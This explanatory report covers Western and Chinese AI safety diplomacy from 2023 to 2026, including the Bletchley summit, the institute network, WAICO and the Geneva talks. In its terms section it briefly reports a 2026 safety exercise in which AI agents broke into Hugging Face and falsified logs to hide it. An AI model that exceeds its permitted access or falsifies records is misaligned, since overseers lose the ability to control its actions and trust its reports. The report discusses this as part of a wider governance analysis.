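# Why Western AI policy has given Chinese AI safety low priority, and the arguments for and against

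## What deprioritising means, and the reasons given for it

Deprioritising Chinese AI safety means giving it less attention, money or diplomatic effort than China's share of artificial intelligence (AI) development would suggest. The United States and China do most of the world's work on advanced AI. Experts in both countries have warned that the technology could do great harm, and in 2023 both governments signed a declaration acknowledging the danger. Western governments, AI companies and safety organisations have nevertheless dealt with China mainly as a competitor. They have paid much less attention to the AI accidents that could start there, the researchers in China who study how to prevent them, and the possibility of working with China to reduce the risks.

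China's share of AI depends on what one counts. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, put the American AI market in 2022 at about $104 billion and the Chinese market at about $40 billion. But 28% of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26% from China, so the neglect looks larger when measured against talent than against market size. Someone can also agree that China gets little attention on safety and think this is justified.

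"Western" mostly means American here, because the US government sets the main limits on chip sales and conducts the official talks with China. Britain also matters because it hosted the first AI safety summit, and the European Union matters because its rules apply to foreign companies.

### The actors

On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China. The Commerce Department writes the chip export rules and houses the government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of the leading models. Among the safety organisations, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that might reduce large risks, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work.

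Bessent's counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TC260, a national standards committee, writes technical requirements for Chinese AI services. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are among the main developers. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a group at Peking University publish safety research, and scholars at Tsinghua University take part in unofficial talks with Americans. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, follows all of this for foreign readers.

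### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards out of them. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, which is one reason Western worries about them differ from worries about, for example, Chinese missiles.

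Misuse means people using AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A partial example occurred in 2026, when nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep powerful models away from the wrong people, who some in Washington would say include the Chinese state. But loss of control could follow from a developer's mistake in any country, so Americans have a reason to want Chinese developers to be good at safety.

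The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to pick one. One English-language paper calls TC260's requirements for generative AI a "safety standard", and another calls them "security requirements". Neither translation is wrong. The document tells companies to watch for models that can deceive humans or copy themselves, which a Western safety researcher would recognise as a safety concern. It also tells them to block content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, which the same researcher would call censorship. Readers may overestimate how much Chinese regulators have in common with Western safety researchers if they notice only the first instruction, or miss the overlap if they notice only the second.

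Even with a good interpreter, the two sides often have different things in mind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter post by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that Chinese participants mostly raised existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss frontier models, catastrophe and loss of control.

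Export controls are limits that the US and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They matter because training and running frontier models takes many of these chips.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have drawn up joint statements, are Track 2. Track 2 meetings can continue when official relations are bad, partly because they commit no government to anything. Either track may produce a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. In its documents, the US government calls the official talks of 2026 the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence".

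### Four meanings of the claim

People who say the West has deprioritised Chinese AI safety may mean any of four complaints, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that Western governments and researchers pay little attention to the risks from Chinese models. That was easier to say in 2024, when Wasil and Durgin could still describe most Chinese language models as lagging quite a bit behind. By late 2026 it is hard to defend, because CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model, and in November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A narrower complaint remains, which is that this attention is not much help in judging how likely a Chinese developer is to lose control of its own system. The reported finding on V4 was how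 far it trails American models, and Bessent was talking about misuse.

Paying little attention to Chinese safety work, which includes regulations, company commitments and research, is a separate matter. Outsiders have to read this work to know whether there is anything to cooperate on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy, and remarked that much of the attention elsewhere had gone to points of conflict. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and what governments and companies write may differ from what they do. Still, the study suggests that Western officials who assume there is no common ground have not looked for it carefully.

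Others object that Western governments leave China out of talks and institutions. Britain invited China to its summit in 2023, but the United States left it out of a 2024 meeting of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks). The American and Chinese governments also held no official talks on AI risk for about two years, before resuming them in 2026. The objection was therefore strong in 2025, but repeating it unchanged in December 2026 is not convincing. Still, the United States has resumed only the talks, which are no substitute for including China among the institutes that compare testing methods.

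The remaining complaint is about funding, but the data are poor. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance in 2021, and that under a tenth of them, or fewer than 100, worked to improve coordination between China and the West. Because this estimate is dated and counts staff, it is only a rough guide to funding or to the present situation. A possible sign of change is a notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background, though this does not show how much it plans to spend.

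Anyone who makes a general claim about deprioritising Chinese AI safety needs to say which activities they would change, because governments and funders can do some without others. For example, a government can test every Chinese model that appears but exclude Chinese officials from discussions, and a foundation can pay American scholars to study Chinese regulation without funding any Chinese laboratory.

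The claim is false in one respect, because Western governments, above all the American government, pay great attention to China as a competitor in AI. Siddiqui and colleagues recount that the export controls began under Trump in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. The Commerce Department tightened them again in November 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, on the day his delegation discussed AI guardrails in Beijing, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. So the dispute is over what kind of attention China gets, and whether attention to competition crowds out other kinds.

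### Reasons for giving Chinese AI safety a low priority

- China is behind, so the most dangerous systems will appear in America first. Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us" in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.
- China is not serious about safety. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast took up the question of whether its AI rules are really a means of controlling information.
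- China would not keep its word. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure it was "a trustworthy partner".
- Cooperation would leak technology. Blumenthal thought theft of intellectual property likely.
- Winning first is the safest course. Bessent has described the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
- Outsiders have no influence in China. Research posts close to the government are usually in state-backed institutions, and 80,000 Hours advises that citizenship matters most there.

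### Replies

- The gap is short, with estimates from spring 2026 mostly between six months and a year, and open weights spread whatever abilities Chinese models reach.
- Chinese safety work is real and growing. 80,000 Hours points to research on frontier systems in Shanghai and Beijing, and to a government framework of 2025 that names loss of control.
- Some risks are beyond any one country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people can misuse a model anywhere, wherever its developer built it, and Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, likewise speaks of shared risks.
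- Exclusion creates rival institutions. President Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).
- Race talk fulfils itself, because each side speeds up and cuts corners on safety when it expects the other to do so.

### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

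- November 2023: The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva. At a second summit, in Seoul, China stays out of the governments' statement while the Chinese company Zhipu joins the companies' pledges.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States hosts a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.
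- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan. Days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a new international organisation for AI cooperation.
- 24 April 2026: With officials alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, a US Treasury official announces that AI will be on the agenda when Trump meets Xi.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two presidents agree to set up an official AI dialogue, which Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China describes as a promise to end a two-year freeze.
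- September 2026: The governments hold the first round of that dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a Washington summit the presidents then agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) records.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries object, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.
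- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
- 27 November 2026: The date that the two governments set for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網.

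## China at Bletchley Park and outside the institute network

Britain invited China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but a year later it joined nine partners in launching a network of AI safety institutes that left China out. Governments found it much easier to discuss AI's risks with China than to plan model tests with it, a difference that was already visible on the second day of the summit.

### The invitation

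James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September 2023. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field, as HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* reported. A week earlier, news had broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied, and some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat.

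In the interview Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023), Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, opposed Chinese attendance. He told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. A week before the summit, Liz Truss wrote to her successor as prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions and that "no reasonable person" expected it to abide by what it agreed at such a summit. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* printed extracts from the letter, including her reminder that Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister when she wrote, had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020.

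Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, arguing that any serious plan for AI had to include an attempt to involve every country that led in the technology.

Truss doubted that China would keep its promises, while Sunak thought that a strategy without China could not work, and both could be right. Sunak had the better case for a first meeting, because the declaration he wanted was a statement of shared concern with very little in it that anyone could break. Truss's objection becomes more serious when an agreement requires a government to disclose information or limit its own activities.

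Britain also had its own reasons for inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that the invitation seemed to contradict British policy, which described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". But the same policy document left room for constructive relations, and Britain wanted to lead in AI governance. Several leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were expected to miss the summit, so a Chinese delegation would give it some of the weight it lacked. Even in the final days, China's attendance was uncertain because Washington had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit.

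China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He defended the open release of AI models and said that every nation had the right to develop AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought the second remark alluded to the chip controls. For *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) asked Drexel and several other experts what the meeting was worth. Drexel expected little. American diplomats had told him that China habitually subordinates shared issues such as climate and space debris to its wider contest with the United States, and he thought that talking about safety might simply buy Beijing time. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an example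 of Washington and Moscow cooperating while relations between them were bad.

Trager's example shows that rivals can cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that the United States and China would. The superpowers of 1968 both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, whereas in 2023 China was itself one of the countries Washington was withholding chips from.

### What China attended on the second day

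On 1 November China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Accounts of 2 November conflict.

Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the final day, 2 November, and Wu was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China that day, he did not answer directly. The next day the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, which nobody had reported. A British spokesperson declined to comment, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A commentary in the South China Morning Post said that Chinese officials were there on both days but that Britain had not invited them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray wrote in the University of Southampton's *Rival powers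 agree that AI poses new risks* that Wu had joined the closed-door meetings of government leaders.

British documents clear up most of the confusion by showing that the day had two tracks. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met "international counterparts". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union as participants in Sunak's session on testing, but not China. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed those expected at his other session with governments, on priorities for the next five years, and China was not among them either.

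China does appear in a different list from the same day, the UK government's list of countries represented when participants backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that, at one of Donelan's roundtables, ministers heard that countries should nominate people to the report's advisory panel.

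Wu was at Bletchley on both days, and he most likely spent the second in the ministerial discussions, not in Sunak's session on testing. Hall and Ray may have been using "leaders" loosely. But none of these documents records which sessions he attended, and Britain may instead have offered China the testing agreement and been turned down. Reuters asked the Chinese ministry why China had not agreed to the proposal, and the ministry declined to say. Dowden's remarks make it more likely that China was excluded than that it refused. He told Bloomberg TV on 1 November that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Protocol may also have mattered a little, since Wu was junior to the others in Sunak's session.

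All the countries at the summit supported the scientific report, but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan, in the words of the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Under that plan, governments would test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release, share results where they safely could, and work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, so this wording could exclude it only on the basis of its interests.

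Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain should not invite China, that others had said it would never get China's agreement, and that "both were wrong". This is fair about the declaration, but nobody had tested the harder question of whether China would accept obligations about its own models.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Over the following year the group that planned the testing became the institute network.

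| Date | Step | Who took part | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Plan for testing models | 10 countries and the EU | Not on the list |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul statement on safety science | The same 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the institute network | 9 countries and the EU | Not a member, though some Chinese experts attended |

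Chinese representatives went to the Seoul summit, where Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety commitments. Probably no one invited China to join the governments' statement on safety institutes, though people often say it declined. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) are exactly the participants in Sunak's session on testing six months earlier, and the statement opens with a reference to that session. China's place outside the network therefore goes back to the session on 2 November 2023.

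The wording also narrowed between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that China and the other Bletchley signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. The smaller group at Seoul announced a network "among key partners".

Ten members of the institute network met in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but attended only as part of the EU, while Kenya attended without having signed. DigiChina found that individual Chinese researchers joined some of the meetings, but their government was not a member.

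### Reasons for leaving China out

Three months after San Francisco, DigiChina could report only private speculation about why China was absent.

One theory was that China was left out of the network because it had no institute to send, but Kenya and Australia had none in November 2024 and were both members. The EU's representative, its AI Office, was a regulator that did almost no research. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, gave plausible reasons why China was slow to found an institute. They described new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that were competing to become the national one. They also thought that Chinese leaders might dislike copying a British and American model, and might fear the embarrassment of founding an institute to join a network that then refused them.

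Later events weaken the theory further. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed an association to represent the country in this kind of setting, yet the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. Perhaps Beijing never applied. An association of research bodies is also a more awkward partner than a single office with a government mandate, because foreign officials have to work out whom it speaks for. But if the lack of an institute had been the main obstacle, one would expect some progress toward membership after the association was formed.

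Distrust explains more of China's absence from the institute network. According to Elmgren and Guest, some American officials reportedly opposed even inviting China to Bletchley. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to work with a rival, and noted that the US government had already raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

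The institutes' testing work makes this distrust harder to dismiss. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out the most it can do, and their techniques could help a rival get more from its own models. The results are also sensitive, because they show which systems are good at which kinds of attack. And companies give the institutes access to their models voluntarily. If a developer thought that its results might reach Beijing, it could stop cooperating, and the institutes would know less about the most capable models.

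This is a good reason to withhold some material from China but not to exclude it altogether, since the members don't share that material freely with each other either. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for national-security tests might best stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They also advised companies not to give the whole network the same access as the American and British institutes. Kenya could evidently be a member without seeing everything the British had learned about American models.

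Washington also wanted the network to serve American interests. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended the network partly to extend American leadership, in the hope that its work would influence European rules for American companies. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China would be an unwelcome member of a group with that purpose, however good its researchers were. CSIS also worried that a larger membership would make the network less nimble, but its concern was about countries without technical expertise, so it does not apply to China.

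### The case for a limited seat

One argument for including China is that AI risks cross borders. A more practical one is that shared testing standards would be worth less if a major developer ignored them. Adan and colleagues accepted the practical argument and looked for a form of membership that would not alarm the US government.

They proposed three tiers. Core members, countries with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared resources. Associates would join working groups and see selected resources but have no vote. Observers could be governments, companies, universities or individual experts, and would contribute to particular projects. China could become an associate. If associate status was too much, the network could admit Chinese organisations, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, as observers.

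A project group with a fixed end date would be the least risky way to try collaborating with China. If the collaboration went badly, the members would lose one project and know better whom to invite to the next. They could also share plenty of material that reveals little sensitive information, including how a government set up its institute, which models need testing and for what, the software for running tests, and what counts as an AI incident. Britain set a precedent at Bletchley by inviting China to only part of the summit.

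The proposal has two weaknesses. First, inviting a laboratory as an observer does not really avoid dealing with the Chinese state. The organisations in China's safety association are all subject to state supervision, according to DigiChina, and some sit under ministries. Second, observer status may hurt China's pride. A government that worried about being refused entry to a Western club may not be much happier as an observer while Kenya is a full member. Still, Wu came to Bletchley on terms that kept him out of the photograph, and his ministry's only visible response was to make it known that he had attended.

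### The network in late 2026

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance for organisations that test AI systems. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

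The network, which abbreviates its new name as NAAIMES, wrote in its guidance that governments outside the network would also need good measurement and good evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance is public, so a laboratory in Shanghai can adopt every recommendation in it. But China has no part in drafting the recommendations and no access to anything the members keep private. Canada's institute argued in a companion piece that testers should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and methods for breaking a model's safeguards. If testers followed this rule consistently, it would protect the dangerous material whether or not China was a member.

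The network's members also lose something from China's absence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that they left the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the impression that Chinese testing bodies had become much more capable within a year and were worth engaging on methods. Several people they met in China raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The network would be an obvious place to discuss this because it aims at internationally recognised methods, but China has no seat there.

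Britain, Canada and the EU therefore do their joint work on testing through a body that does not include China, but each can still deal with Chinese institutions separately. In October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting, Britain's institute met its would-be counterpart in Beijing. This suggests that British officials saw no contradiction between talking to Chinese testers and founding a network without them.

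Britain has since moved closer to Washington on the supply of AI technology. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on AI supply chains, promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) does not list Canada or the EU among the signatories. The accord covers chips, ports and power, not safety tests, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded with a broader objection to "closed, exclusive groupings". Three years after Sunak defended the invitation to China, the United States, not Britain, has the official AI dialogue with Beijing, and Britain coordinates a network that China has not joined.

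### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 the warning that exclusion would create rival institutions seemed to come true. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No major Western democracy was among the founders. A month later 38 countries had signed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post.

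China was outside the network in 2024, proposed the organisation in July 2025 and founded it a year later. This sequence fits the warning, but there are good reasons to doubt that China proposed and founded the organisation because it was outside the network.

The idea behind WAICO predates China's exclusion from the institute network. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley and a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chatham House read the initiative at the time as an allusion to the American restrictions. If exclusion drove China to build its own institutions, exclusion from the chip market is a more likely cause than exclusion from the institute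 network, which did not yet exist.

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in AP's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. That may explain why Beijing pressed ahead in 2026, but it can't explain the original proposal, which Premier Li Qiang made five months before Pax Silica began. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* observed at that stage that too few details were public to judge what the organisation would become.

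WAICO also does different work from the institutes. Its programme is mostly training, infrastructure and access to AI for poorer countries, and Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) cites an academic comparison of WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies, which found that none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre. A Chinese seat in the institute network would not have helped an Indonesian ministry that wants computing power, so WAICO would probably have found members anyway.

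A weaker form of the warning still holds. China had no place in the Western testing group, so it had little to lose by starting an organisation without the West. If WAICO starts work on testing standards, the countries with the most experience of government testing will not be part of the discussion.

Whether this is a danger depends on what WAICO is for. One reading is that Beijing built it to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the United Nations agreed on anything binding, and that the absence of Western democracies suits Beijing. Another is that WAICO complements the UN's work. Its programme closely resembles the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing. When all UN members held their first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that same month, governments made capacity building their priority, while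 most of the non-government groups that submitted views put safety first. On this second reading, WAICO offers many governments what they have been asking for, and the UN could connect the two efforts.

Graylin, who wrote the part of the Shanghai report on WAICO, thought the organisation was competitive in intent but complementary in substance. He recommended engagement, and suggested that Western governments seek observer status, take part in technical work on testing standards, and try to make WAICO's programmes fit with the proposed UN fund. Adan and colleagues had suggested much the same arrangement for China in the institute network. The arrangement seems sensible, because an observer gives up very little and would be among the first to learn if training courses were turning into technical standards. The main objection is that Western observers would lend respectability to an organisation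 whose host treats AI safety largely as control of information.

In August, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Such a letter would make the competitive reading more accurate than it is now, since governments that joined for the training places would have to take a side. Kenya would be in an especially odd position because AI Central lists it among WAICO's African founders and it has belonged to the institute network from the start.

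## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the doubt about good faith

American and Chinese officials met only once during Joe Biden's presidency to discuss the risks of AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and they reached no agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, has since cited the meeting as evidence that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. If he is right, Washington has good reason to expect little from such talks.

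### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Washington said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems". Beijing spoke more generally of cooperation on AI, including a dialogue between the governments. AI Safety in China noted that Beijing listed AI first among the areas of cooperation, while Washington listed it third. Neither government gave a date or an agenda.

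An expert told Breaking Defense (2023) before the summit that the White House was also interested in discussing AI and the control of nuclear weapons. There were hopes of a joint statement, but none came. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

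Six months later, just before the Geneva meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted only to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and on how each government was dealing with them. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024), they did not want a joint statement or joint research, and American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation", which ruled out bargaining over the export controls.

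The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side then met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House (2024) said it also included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

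Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the export controls. The governments' own summaries were more polite, but each included a complaint about the other. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing called them professional and constructive, and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), it had also stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression".

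### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The two sides at least agreed in Geneva that they did not want a computer to start a nuclear war. A week later, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks. The State Department had already pressed China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE (2024).

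On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, 2024). USIP noted that China had never made such a statement before. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the former adviser Sullivan (2026) writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing meant openly differing from Moscow. When a reporter in Lima pointed out that China had declined to join a comparable pledge in Seoul only a few months earlier, Sullivan would not guess why Beijing had changed its position, according to the White House transcript (2024).

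The sentence binds neither country to much. It does not provide for inspections or define human control, and it appears only in the two governments' published accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty. According to Dawn, China's summary echoed the American wording.

The agreement is also narrower than people often suggest. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either military could let AI watch for incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person gives the order. A leader with a few minutes to decide might have little information besides the AI's warning.

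Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving an AI control of nuclear weapons. He called the statement risk reduction rather than arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. The incoming Trump administration had not assured him that it would continue the work. It was also unclear whether Beijing would, since separate talks on nuclear arms had briefly resumed and then stalled, as ThePrint reported.

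### The argument that Beijing wants chips

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire explains why he expected no good faith from the Chinese side. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to deal with this risk. But he thinks the Chinese government worries far more about falling further behind the United States and sees safety talks as a chance to obtain the technology to catch up. His main evidence is the Geneva talks. By his account, the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips.

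McGuire also discusses arms control, which he worked on at the State Department during Trump's first term. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and he thinks it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI in the same way.

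His last comparison is with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but within nine months of it the two countries had signed agreements on a crisis hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The crisis gave leaders on both sides a visceral sense of what they had to prevent, and Chinese leaders have no memory of a similar experience.

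McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen the chip controls and hope that is enough, wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to have the effect the Cuban missile crisis had, or tighten the controls until China is so far behind that it wants limits on American AI. He recommends tightening the controls while holding a dialogue limited to safety.

Two months before the Geneva talks, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had already doubted Beijing's motives in *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), published by Force Distance Times. They argued that China exploits other countries' willingness to cooperate on public goods, which benefit everyone, such as a stable climate. They wrote that China made climate pledges but kept building coal plants, voted for sanctions on North Korea but then helped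 it evade them, and withheld critical information in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser limits on technology, break its side of the deal, and then demand more.

### Bad faith or a bad agenda

McGuire's description of the Chinese delegation is incomplete. Four of the six bodies on the White House's list deal with technology, industry or the economy, so China did not send only diplomats. But a ministry's name is weak evidence of how much its official knew about frontier models. Geopolitechs reports that some Americans complained privately that the delegation leaned heavily toward diplomats and general policy officials. The attendees' accounts support that complaint, so McGuire is probably right about how the talks went.

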